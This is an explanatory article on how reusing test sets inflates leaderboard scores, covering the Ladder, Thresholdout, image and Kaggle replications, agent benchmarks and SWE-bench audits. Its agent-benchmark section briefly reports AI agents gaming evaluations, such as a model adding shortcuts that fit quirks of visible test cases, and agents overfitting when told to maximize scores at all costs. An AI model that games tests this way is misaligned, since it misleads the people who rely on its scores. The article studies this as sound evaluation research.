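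On fresh questions the final entry would still score 50%, because its votes on them are still random. In general, its excess over 50% on the test set is about (1/π)√(k/n) as long as k is much smaller than n, so quadrupling the number of submissions doubles the excess.

| Random submissions | Expected score of the best one | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
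| 400 | 51.5% | 56.3% | 50% |
| 1,600 | 51.7% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

The random sets are fixed in advance, so the earlier bound covers all of them. The bound fails only for the last submission, because that one depends on the earlier scores. Blum and Hardt's version discards the sets that score below half instead of flipping them, and would reach about 54.5% with 400 submissions.

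Rounding the scores helps little unless it is very coarse. The attack works with scores accurate only to about 1/√n, which is a full percentage point here, and Kaggle rounded to five decimal places. Limiting submissions helps more. Netflix allowed each team one upload a day, or about 1,000 over the whole contest, and the quiz set had about 1.4 million ratings. On a yes-or-no test of that size, 1,000 random submissions would raise the score by less than one percentage point.

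A careful analyst can unintentionally do something similar to submitting coin flips. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 attributes that might predict a yes-or-no label. All the data were noise. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough in both the training and holdout data and had the same sign in both. The analyst then combined the 500 strongest into a simple classifier and scored it on the same holdout.

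The score was over 63%, although the true accuracy was 50%. Checking each attribute against held-out data selected attributes that happened to fit the holdout, just as step 2 of the attack does, even though the check looks like good practice. The holdout would have given an unbiased score if the analyst had used it only once, at the end.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt propose releasing less information. A leaderboard only has to show the best result so far, so it doesn't need to report an accurate score for every failed attempt. Their algorithm, the Ladder, records the best published score and treats each new submission as follows.

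1. Score the submission on the test set, without showing the result.
2. If it beats the published best by more than a fixed step, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise, show the old best score again.

If the step is 5 points, accuracy can rise by a step at most about 20 times, however many models people submit. All other submissions get the same uninformative reply. A contest can therefore unfold in far fewer ways, so the union bound has to cover far fewer models. Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step, the published best score will very probably be within a margin of order (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3) of the true best so far. As with models chosen in advance, k appears only inside a logarithm.

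The guarantee is weak for test sets of ordinary size. For 10,000 examples and 400 submissions, the theorem gives a margin of about 16 points at 95% confidence, even with the best step size. A million submissions would raise it only to about 19. On an ordinary leaderboard, the majority-vote attack needs roughly 3,000 submissions to produce errors of that size, so the theorem proves that the Ladder is safer only beyond that point.

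In simulations, the Ladder did much better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt attacked both kinds of leaderboard using 4,000 random labels. The ordinary leaderboard soon showed a badly inflated score, while the Ladder's stayed within the range expected for the luckiest of that many random entries. The Ladder held up because random entries rarely set records. Only six or seven out of 400 would be expected to beat every earlier entry, so an attacker who sees only the records has very few useful votes to combine.

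The Ladder does not show real improvements smaller than its step. The step that gives the 16-point margin is between 5 and 6 points, far more than the usual gap between neighbors on a leaderboard. Blum and Hardt therefore also offer a practical version, which publishes a new score when the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the two models. If the models differ on 10% of 10,000 examples, one standard error is only about 0.3 points. However, Blum and Hardt call their use of this significance test "primarily heuristic".

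Blum and Hardt tried the practical version of the Ladder on 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest about photo quality. The rankings barely changed, with only a few swaps among the top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the result is evidence that the Ladder does entrants little harm, but not that they needed it.

The Ladder also assumes that the host can tell entrants apart. If each team has its own Ladder, a team with several accounts gets several sets of replies. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts one participant holds. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) adds random noise to the method, which makes the error shrink as n^(−0.4) instead of n^(−1/3). Halving the error then takes about 5.7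 times as much test data instead of eight times.

An even stricter version reports only whether the new model beat the best so far, a single bit of feedback. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tried this with AI agents that design and train models. With 5,000 test examples and a limit of 50 submissions and seven improvements, the guaranteed margin is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh improvement. Tight limits make the guarantee useful at realistic test set sizes. On all eight datasets, the agents given this limited feedback did as well as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better.

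Sun and colleagues use similar feedback for AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves, and guarantee that every accepted change is probably a real improvement. Their method requires stronger evidence as the search goes on. Suppose there are eight candidates per round, 10,000 test examples, a 5% error rate and models that disagree on a tenth of the examples. By their formula, the smallest improvement the method can reliably detect is about 1.2 points in the first round, and about 4 points in round 200 if it has accepted ten changes by then.

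In their experiments, up to 20.7% of the changes that other methods accepted were not real improvements, while their own method accepted no such changes. Yet the final systems were about equally good, with theirs within 0.04 points of the best alternatives. Accepting some useless changes evidently did little harm there, although it would have misled anyone who counted those changes as progress.

### The reusable holdout

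The Ladder suits a contest, where only the best score matters. A research team checking many ideas may want an answer about each one, and Dwork and colleagues designed the reusable holdout for this situation. The team can use its training data freely but can consult the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout.

1. The team asks about some quantity, such as a classifier's accuracy.
2. Thresholdout computes it on both the training data and the holdout, and checks whether the two results differ by more than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise.
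3. If they agree, it returns the training result. The team learns only that the holdout roughly confirms it.
4. If they disagree, the team has probably overfitted. Thresholdout returns the holdout result with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, Thresholdout stops answering.

The method of adding noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for protecting personal data. The noise ensures that replacing any single example would hardly change the probability of any answer. The answers therefore reveal little about the peculiarities of one sample, so a team that builds on them has little to overfit to.

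Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer will be close to the truth until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that reveal overfitting grows more slowly than the square of the holdout's size. Unlike a contest host's rules, the guarantee doesn't require anyone to limit or declare their analyses in advance.

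On the pure-noise data, Thresholdout prevented the false 63% accuracy. In a second simulation, 20 of the 10,000 attributes carried a weak signal, and the analyst could still find a good classifier with Thresholdout. The method therefore prevented overfitting without hiding all the useful information.

However, it makes answers less precise. With the 4-point threshold used in these simulations, a reported accuracy could be off by about that much even when the team had done nothing wrong. A careless team can also use up the budget and lose access to its holdout.

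The largest drawback is the amount of data required. With the constants in the theorem, it would take about 100 million holdout examples to guarantee 400 answers to within 4 points with 95% confidence and a budget of ten. Dwork and colleagues did not intend those constants for direct use, and their simulations used 10,000 examples and looser settings. The simulation results were encouraging, but the proof does not cover a team that copies those settings.

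### How likely is the worst case?

The attacks combine many submissions only to exploit the test set. Blum and Hardt suggest that ordinary researchers behave more safely. If they use a test set only to check whether a new model beats the previous best by a clear margin, they are in effect running the Ladder themselves.

This explanation is less convincing for benchmarks that report many scores. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) considers leaderboards where users can weight several criteria as they like. Few submissions can set a record in one ranking, but many can be the best under some weighting, and each new winner reveals something about the test set. Allouah and Duchi prove that the amount of test data needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of criteria, until it reaches the order of √k. For a fixed number of criteria, it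 grows only as ln k.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks. Each submission was a random rule that sent each question to one of two existing models, and the final entry was a majority vote of the rules that had done well. When the leaderboard showed only total scores that set a new record, the final entry came first on the reused questions but not on held-out ones in 48.5% of trials, averaged over the four benchmarks. The figure rose to 95.2% when the leaderboard also showed task-by-task results for each rule that no earlier entry had equaled or beaten on every task. The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in normal development.

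An attacker also needs more submissions to overfit a test when each question has many possible answers, as Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) show in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*. Their best attack on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, started from a good existing model and gained about 3 percentage points with 5,000 submissions. With the same number of submissions, the majority vote would gain about 10 points on a yes-or-no test of pure noise that also had 50,000 examples.

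Real models are also much more alike than sets of random answers. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two of them typically agreed on 85% of images, meaning both were right or both were wrong. Models with the same accuracy but independent mistakes would agree on 62%. Testing a near copy of an earlier model therefore adds little to the risk that some model gets a misleading score by chance.

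Bertran and colleagues offer a related explanation, that successful methods are simple to describe. They had one AI agent develop models using test feedback, then gave a fresh agent a description of the method only 32 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The second agent never saw the test set or its scores, but it came within 5% of the first agent's result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. A description that short can hold little information about the peculiarities of thousands of test examples. When the researchers let agents see the test examples and told them to maximize the score at all costs, the agents overfit, and those gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from a short description.

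These explanations are compatible, and they fit the experiments in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026), where tuning models directly on test data usually inflated their scores only slightly and hardly changed their ranking. But the theory doesn't show how much a particular leaderboard has been affected. After 400 submissions to a yes-or-no test with 10,000 examples, the top score could be 6 points too high or almost exactly right, and the only way to find out is to score the model on new data.

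## What happened when models were scored on fresh test data

Image classifiers lost up to 15 points of accuracy when researchers scored them on newly collected pictures, but the models that had led on the old test sets still led on the new ones. Results from more than a hundred Kaggle contests also suggest that reusing test sets does far less harm than the worst-case theory allows. Scores have held up less well when the fresh data came from a different source, or when entrants could work directly on the cases used to score them.

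### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been tuning models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for almost a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for both datasets by repeating the original process, then scored a broad range of published models on them.

CIFAR-10's images come from a larger collection called Tiny Images. Recht and colleagues took 2,000 more from it, keeping the original mix of keywords, and two graduate students on the team labeled them following the original instructions. For ImageNet, they gathered candidate images that users had uploaded to Flickr at about the same time as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, looked at 48 images at a time and selected those that showed a given object. The final ImageNet test set had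 10,000 images, ten for each class.

An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it. Images that nearly everyone selects are usually clear and typical, and models find them easier. To keep the new test as hard as the old one, Recht and colleagues mixed some original ImageNet images into the workers' grids. They then chose new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the originals within each class.

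Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. With five guesses per picture instead of one, the best model fell from 96% to 90%, roughly the level of the leading entry in the 2013 ImageNet contest.

Three things could have lowered the scores:

old score − new score = adaptive overfitting + difference between the two sources + sampling error.

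With 10,000 new images, sampling error is unlikely to exceed one point. To tell the other two causes apart, Recht and colleagues compared early models with recent ones. Recent models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test set, so adaptive overfitting should have inflated their scores the most, and their lead should have shrunk on new images. It grew instead. In percentages, the scores lie close to two straight lines:

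CIFAR-10: new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A one-point gain on the old test corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 points on the new ImageNet images. The ranking barely changed. On ImageNet, the top model on the old test came third on the new one, the fourth-ranked model came first, and AlexNet was 64th on both.

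The slope of 1.7 doesn't mean that progress had been faster than anyone thought. Scores near 100% have little room to spread out, and a harder test gives them more. Recht and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a classifier with skill s has

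accuracy = Φ((s − μ)/√(σ² + 1)),

where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into the share of the curve below it. Raising μ lowers every score but leaves the order alone. Converting accuracies back into positions on the curve puts the two tests on a comparable scale. On CIFAR-10, an early method based on random features went from 85.6% to 73.1%, and the best network went from 98.4% to 95.5%. The gap between them widened from 12.8 points to 22.4, but on the converted scale it is 1.08 on both tests. By this measure, the gain carried over in full but did not grow.

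Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss overfitting that inflates every model's score equally. Such overfitting would mislead someone who needs to know a model's accuracy, but not someone choosing between two models.

### Why the new images were harder

Small choices in collecting the images had a large effect. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the new ImageNet test from the same Flickr candidates and removed mislabeled images from each.

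| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selected by at least 70% of workers | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Accuracy differs by 14 points between the hardest and easiest versions, which is about the range of accuracy among the neural networks that followed AlexNet.

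Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that the matched version did not truly match ImageNet. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so each selection frequency was subject to chance error. ImageNet's creators had already discarded most of the confusing pictures, but the Flickr candidates still included many. Among pictures that eight out of ten workers selected, those from Flickr were therefore more likely than those from ImageNet to be confusing ones that had scored well by chance.

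Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins. Coins in one pile always land heads, and coins in the other are fair. If someone flips every coin ten times, about one fair coin in a thousand will land heads every time. Those fair coins now have the same record as the trick coins, but ten more flips would distinguish them.

The researchers measured selection frequencies again by showing each image to 40 new workers. The original images now averaged 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, although the new ones had scored slightly higher in the earlier data. After correcting for the bias, Engstrom and colleagues attributed 8.1 points of the 11.7-point average drop to harder images. That leaves 3.6 points, give or take 1.5, for adaptive overfitting and every other difference between the test sets. The split depends on the statistical method. A simple reweighting left 5.7 points unexplained,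 and a standard bias correction left 4.6.

The correction strengthens the case against serious overfitting, because only a few points of the drop could now come from test-set reuse. The finding about rankings still stands, since every model was tested on the same harder images. The correction also means that a drop on fresh data is weak evidence of overfitting by itself, even when researchers collected the data carefully.

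### Public and private scores on Kaggle

In most of its contests, Kaggle randomly splits one dataset into public and private test sets, which avoids the matching problem. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. The amount by which public scores exceed private ones is an estimate of adaptive overfitting.

The researchers looked first at all submissions and then at the top 10% by public score, which had the most opportunity to overfit. For contests scored by accuracy, they also calculated whether the gaps between public and private scores were larger than chance would produce. In most contests, the two scores agreed closely. The best submissions may have overfit somewhat, but typically by less than one percentage point of accuracy. The Netflix Prize fits this pattern.

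One contest, on predicting voting outcomes, drew 35,247 submissions but had only 696 public examples. With so many submissions and so few examples, the worst-case bound places no limit on the error, yet Roelofs and colleagues treat the contest as typical of a group that showed little overfitting. One likely reason for the limited overfitting is that the submissions came from many separate teams, and each team learned mainly from its own scores.

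Most of the exceptions can be explained by how the test data was divided or by how little of it there was. In a 2014 contest on decoding brain recordings, the test data came from seven people, and the hosts divided it by person instead of at random. The public leaderboard showed how well a method worked on some people's brains, and the private one showed how well it worked on others'. Other exceptions had very small test sets. One contest had 400 public and 100 private examples, and another had 209 of each. With 209 examples in each set, the gap between the public and private scores of a model with 80% accuracy has a standard error of about 3.9 points, so a gap of several points can appear without any overfitting.

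Roelofs and colleagues compared scores instead of ranks because ranks exaggerate small differences. If hundreds of entries have almost the same public score, tiny chance differences can move an entry dozens of places. Such a move matters less to a sponsor that wants a good method than to an entrant hoping for a prize, because the entries changing places are nearly equal.

### Why reuse did so little damage

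Recht and colleagues point out that ordinary research produces a much narrower range of models than the worst case allows. Researchers train nearly all the networks with similar methods on the same data, and discard any that fit that data badly. This leaves relatively few ways for a model to match the peculiarities of a test set.

Mania and colleagues found that all 66 of their ImageNet models were right on 27.8% of the images and all were wrong on 4.7%. A typical pair of models was either both right or both wrong on 85% of images, so any lead due to chance must come from the other 15%. For two equally accurate models and 50,000 images, the standard error of the difference in their scores is √(0.15/50,000), or 0.17 points. If the models made independent mistakes, it would be 0.28 points.

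Mania and colleagues calculate that, with this much similarity, a test set can accurately score about four times as many models chosen in advance. The number rises to about 100 million if some images are easy for every model and the models err independently on the rest. Real models' errors are not fully independent, because they share mistakes on hard images, but Mania and colleagues expect this to raise the number further.

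Similarity between models also helps prevent overfitting to the test set when each model depends on earlier results. Mania and colleagues ran an automated search that used the performance of earlier designs to create new networks for CIFAR-10. Twenty randomly chosen networks from the search agreed on 97.5% of images on average, so about ten times as many models could be tested on the same data as the standard calculation allows. Similar models can still improve on one another, since two that agree on 85% of images can differ in accuracy by up to 15 percentage points.

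But similarity gives no protection when the data change. Models that make the same mistakes can all fail together on unfamiliar material.

### Two contests that tested entries on outside material

Two Kaggle contests that ended in 2020 tested their entries on data from new sources, with very different results. The Deepfake Detection Challenge, which Facebook (now Meta) organized with partners, offered $1 million in prizes for software that could detect face-swapped videos. It drew 2,114 teams and about 35,000 submissions.

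*The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest whose public leaderboard used 4,000 clips that the organizers had made from footage of paid actors. The private test set had 10,000 clips. Half were of the same kind, but with new actors and a few extra distortions, and the other half came from the internet.

Meta AI's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) gives an accuracy of 82.56% for the best model on the public data and 65.18% for the best on the private data. These figures belong to different models, so the 17-point gap doesn't show how much any one model's accuracy fell. The winner, Selim Seferbekov, had ranked fourth on the public leaderboard.

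The percentages may also be converted log losses rather than the share of clips each model judged correctly. The contest ranked entries by log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability a model gave to the right answer. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.693. Seferbekov's private log loss was 0.42798, and e^(−0.42798) is 0.6518, which matches the reported 65.18%. Converting the public leader's 82.56% back the same way gives a log loss of about 0.19.

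The scores for the two halves of the private set show where the winners lost ground.

| Team, in final order | Public rank | Log loss on new actor clips | Log loss on internet videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 4 | 0.1983 | 0.6605 |
| WM | 37 | 0.1787 | 0.6805 |
| NtechLab | 6 | 0.1703 | 0.7039 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 10 | 0.1882 | 0.6831 |
| The Medics | 17 | 0.2157 | 0.6621 |

The winners did about as well on new actor clips as the leader had done on the public ones, but their performance fell sharply on internet videos. There, four of the five did only slightly better than answering 50% every time, and NtechLab did slightly worse than that.

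Log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so it overstates the failure. Dolhansky and colleagues also report a measure that depends only on how a model ranks videos. Given one fake and one genuine video from the internet, the best models would score the fake higher about 73% of the time.

Across all submissions, models that did well on actor clips also tended to do well on internet videos, but among the five winners the ranking on one was nearly the reverse of the ranking on the other. Some reversal is normal when winners are chosen by combined score, because a winner that was weaker on one half of the test data had to be stronger on the other. Still, a company that chose the winner with the best score on actor clips would have got the one with the worst score on internet videos.

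Detecting fakes in real use would be harder still. Half of the test clips were fakes, but Dolhansky and colleagues suggest that fakes may make up less than one in a million videos in ordinary traffic. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flagged just 1% of genuine videos would raise at least 10,000 false alarms for every fake present.

The other contest was the PANDA challenge, in which entrants built algorithms to grade prostate cancer from microscope images of biopsies. *Artificial intelligence for diagnosis and Gleason grading of prostate cancer* (Bulten, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) reports that 1,010 teams submitted 34,262 versions in three months. The training data were 10,616 biopsies from one Dutch and one Swedish center. The score was a weighted kappa, which measures how well two graders agree. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and large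 disagreements lower it more than small ones.

After the contest, the organizers reran 15 teams' algorithms on biopsies that the developers had never seen. On 545 biopsies from the original two centers, the algorithms' average agreement with specialists was 0.931. Agreement was lower on biopsies that other laboratories had prepared and scanned: 0.862 on 741 from the United States and 0.868 on 330 from another Swedish source. Agreement among the specialists who set the American reference grades was 0.907.

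Part of this modest fall may come from the mix of patients. The two most severe grades made up 18% of the biopsies from the original centers but 6% of the American ones, and when grades vary less, mistakes of the same size lower kappa more. On the other hand, Bulten and colleagues chose the 15 teams from volunteers in the contest's top 30, partly for their scores on the biopsies from the original centers. The pathologist who graded all the outside Swedish biopsies had also graded the Swedish training data, so the algorithms might have learned that person's habits. The American biopsies had no such link to the training data, and the result on them was nearly the same as on the Swedish ones.

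The two contests used different metrics, so their drops in score are not directly comparable. The number of submissions was almost the same in both, so it cannot explain why one set of winners held up on outside data and the other did not. A more likely explanation is how closely the training data resembled the outside data. Prostate tissue looks much the same in California as in Sweden, although laboratories prepare and scan it differently, and entrants had already worked with data from two centers. In the other contest, the outside videos included makeup tutorials, paintings and fakes made by unknown methods. People who make fakes can also change their methods to escape detection.

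### When AI agents can work on the test cases

More recent tests score AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks using software tools. In the CODS-2025 competition, 149 teams registered to build agents for maintaining industrial equipment such as chillers. Every team had to use the same language model, so they competed on how the agent planned a job in one track and how it executed a given plan in the other. Patel, Shyalika and colleagues (2026) report in *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* that only 11 teams completed both tracks.

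The organizers rescored each team's best public entry on hidden tasks about unfamiliar types of equipment. On the planning track, with 20 teams, public and hidden ranks had a correlation of 0.69, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, but the average score fell from 54.0% to 42.7%. On the execution track, with 13 teams, the average fell by only 1.4 points, but the correlation was −0.13. The public leader dropped from 72.7% to 45.5%, while two other teams rose from 45.5% to 63.6%.

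Patel and colleagues conclude that public execution scores carry no signal about hidden performance, a stronger claim than their data support. The public and hidden tests had only 11 tasks each, so the leader lost three tasks and the two rising teams gained two. At a score of 55%, 11 tasks give a standard error of 15 points, enough noise to hide a real relation between the rankings. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, gives the execution correlation a 95% interval of about −0.64 to 0.45 and calls the result "suggestive only". It proposes ranking agents by how well their standing forecasts performance on new tasks, but this score is still untested.

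*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, November 2026) provides much more data. It tested 14 AI models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft, and let each model try every task eight times. In each attempt, the model received some visible example cases and had 4 to 18 hours to improve its solution. A separate program then scored the solution on hidden cases. On 21 of the tasks, the researchers could also score the same solution on the visible cases. They scaled scores so that 0 was the score of the starting solution and 100 was an estimate of the best attainable score.

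Solutions scored 18 points higher on visible cases than on hidden ones. When asked to forecast both scores from a log of each run, the models predicted a gap of only 5.5 points and overestimated the hidden scores by 21 points on average. On two tasks, the researchers gave finished runs another hour and told some agents to validate every change against the visible cases. These agents scored no better than agents given a neutral instruction.

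As with the image classifiers, the visible scores were too high, but the 14 models ranked in nearly the same order on visible and hidden cases, with a correlation of 0.96. That correlation somewhat overstates how well visible scores rank models, because the models' hidden scores ranged from about 1 to 55, and models that far apart are easy to rank. Picking the best of a model's eight attempts by visible score also raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random pick, about half the gain from a perfect choice.

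The gap between visible and hidden scores can change the order of closely matched models. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the gap was 35 points, about twice the median for the other models, and ranking by visible scores would have moved it from eighth place to fifth. On two tasks that involved reconstructing mechanical parts, Argon ranked first on the visible parts but seventh and eighth on the hidden ones. In a database task, it added shortcuts that relied on quirks of the practice data.

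How far this undermines the older results depends on what the visible and hidden cases have in common. On nine of the tasks, the researchers drew both kinds of case in the same way. The gap was 3.1 points or less on five of these, similar to the gaps on Kaggle. But the average over all nine was 10.6, so the other four averaged at least about 20. One reason for these larger gaps is that engineering solutions can fail completely. About one in seven software attempts passed every visible check but scored zero on the hidden workloads.

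The gap was larger where the hidden cases were designed to differ from the visible ones. In a task on detecting faults in unfamiliar machines, every solution had a perfect visible score, so those scores could not be used to rank them. Across the 21 tasks, the more the visible scores overstated performance, the less they helped in choosing an attempt. These averages may exaggerate the problem in ordinary engineering, because Cole and colleagues rejected tasks on which leading agents already did well.

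The agents also had much more access than Kaggle entrants. A Kaggle team sees a score for its predictions but not the correct answers. An *OWE-Bench* agent could examine the visible cases, sometimes with their answers, and test against them for hours. Its visible score is therefore closer to a score on training data than to one on a public leaderboard. An agent that writes its own program can also add a special rule for a single case, so the *OWE-Bench* tests may lack the protection that a narrow range of models gave the image tests.

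The older finding probably still holds for comparing clearly different models when the organizers keep the test cases hidden and draw them from the same source. It is much less reliable for close rankings of agents that can study the test cases, because the agent that fits those cases most closely can outrank a better one. Contamination, where a test's questions or answers appear in a language model's training data, can give the model similar access even if the organizers never intended it.

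## Audits of language-model leaderboards

A contest host such as Kaggle can hide a test's answers from entrants. This is much harder with language models, because developers train them on text from much of the web, and that text may include the test. Developers also run many of the tests themselves and choose which results to publish.

Auditors have found three faults in leaderboard scores. Contamination lets a model answer partly from memory. Broken grading rejects correct work or accepts incomplete work. Selective reporting occurs when a developer tries many versions of a model and publishes only the best result. Writing new questions reduces contamination but doesn't fix broken grading or selective reporting.

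### How tests get into training data

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) list several ways a model may be trained on a test's questions or similar ones. Developers may collect the test files from the web, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. They may also fine-tune the model on similar questions, and some may deliberately add test questions to the training data to raise a score.

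Contamination doesn't depend on feedback from the test, so it can inflate the score of even a model's first submission, and limiting submissions doesn't prevent it. The inflation can also differ between models and so change their ranking.

Outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contained, so they look for indirect signs of memorization. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o reword 100 MMLU questions and gave both versions to six models. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5% when the rewording replaced direct references to a question's subject with indirect descriptions. This is weak evidence of memorization because each model's score has a standard error of about 5 points, and a question that GPT-4o made vaguer would be harder even for a model that had memorized nothing. GPT-4o itself scored almost nine points higher on its own plain paraphrases than on the originals.

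*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that sorted problems from two sets of short programming problems by how closely they resembled models' training data. Models did better on the most similar problems than on the least similar ones, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Some of that gap may reflect difficulty rather than memorization, since problems that resemble a lot of existing code may be easier.

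### Grading repairs to real software

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, has produced more direct evidence. It tests whether a model can fix real problems in 12 open-source software projects. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) that a human programmer has already resolved. The model receives the issue's text and the project's code from before the fix, and must write its own fix.

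Hidden tests then grade the result. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others check that the change hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

The tests for each SWE-bench task come from the original programmer's pull request, a proposed change to a software project. The programmer wrote them to check one particular solution, so they may reject a different solution that works equally well. In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove tasks with this problem. Three software developers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

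Epoch AI is a research group that runs the test independently, and its page *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the remaining tasks had errors. The group cuts off network access and deletes the project's later history so that a model can't look up the human fix, but these precautions don't help if the model has already memorized it.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

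The leading score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the models' limitations caused the remaining failures. OpenAI selected 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

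The audit found serious flaws in 82 of the audited tasks, or 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, the tests for one task, which concerns a tool that draws diagrams of programs, require a function named "get_annotation". The task description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description left out. One such task came from a pull request that fixed three issues. Its description covered only one of them, but its tests covered all three. The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

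The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, which are the most likely to be flawed. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the whole set, and there may be more because OpenAI didn't audit the rest. A model that solved every task except these 82 would score 83.6%, just 2.7 points above the leading score.

OpenAI's newer model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that wasn't in the description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that Django, the project in question, might have added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. A programmer working on the issue when it was new could not have known that. Solving 31 tasks adds 6.2 points to a model's score, slightly more than the six-month rise in the leading score.

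OpenAI searched more widely for memorized answers by using GPT-5 to prompt three models about each task over 15 turns, with GPT-5 changing its approach as it went. The models were a chat version of GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so in one case from the task's ID number alone.

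This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI competes with the makers of two of the models, but it found the same problem in its own. The models could have seen the fixes without seeing SWE-bench itself, since the fixes are now part of widely used public software. OpenAI published examples of memorized fixes, but no estimate of how many points memorization had added to any model's score.

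OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software work, and stopped reporting its scores. The audit supports that conclusion for the last few points of improvement. It casts much less doubt on large differences, because 82 flawed tasks cannot account for a 40-point gap between an old model and a new one.

### The replacement had similar faults

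OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Models questioned in the same way had given fewer memorized answers on those tasks, and none had reproduced a complete fix. Within eight months, however, the leading score on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, describes a second audit. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated them by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final judgment. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task. The agents and researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and the engineers identified 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation five months after making it.

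| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro, public tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 500 | 731 |
| Leading score reported with the audit | 80.9% | 80.3% |
| Tasks that reviewers examined closely | 138 | 286 |
| Tasks they judged broken | 82 | 200 or 249 |
| Broken tasks as a share of the whole set | at least 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |

The leading model failed 19.7% of the tasks. Even if every one of those failures was on a broken task, there were not enough failures to cover all the broken tasks:

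share both broken and passed ≥ 30% − 19.7% = 10.3%.

At least a tenth of the tasks were therefore broken ones that the model passed. The minimum is 56 tasks by the agents' count and 105 by the engineers'. If the model was as likely to pass a broken task as a sound one, about 24% of all tasks would be broken ones that it passed.

A model can pass a broken task because the tests check so little that an incomplete fix gets through. But this was the main fault in only 4.1% of all tasks according to the agents' route, and 9.4% according to the engineers. That leaves at least 26 tasks by the first count, or 36 by the second, that the model passed despite a misleading description or an unstated requirement. It might have guessed the missing detail from nearby code or remembered the original fix. The reviewers might also have been too strict about what counted as broken.

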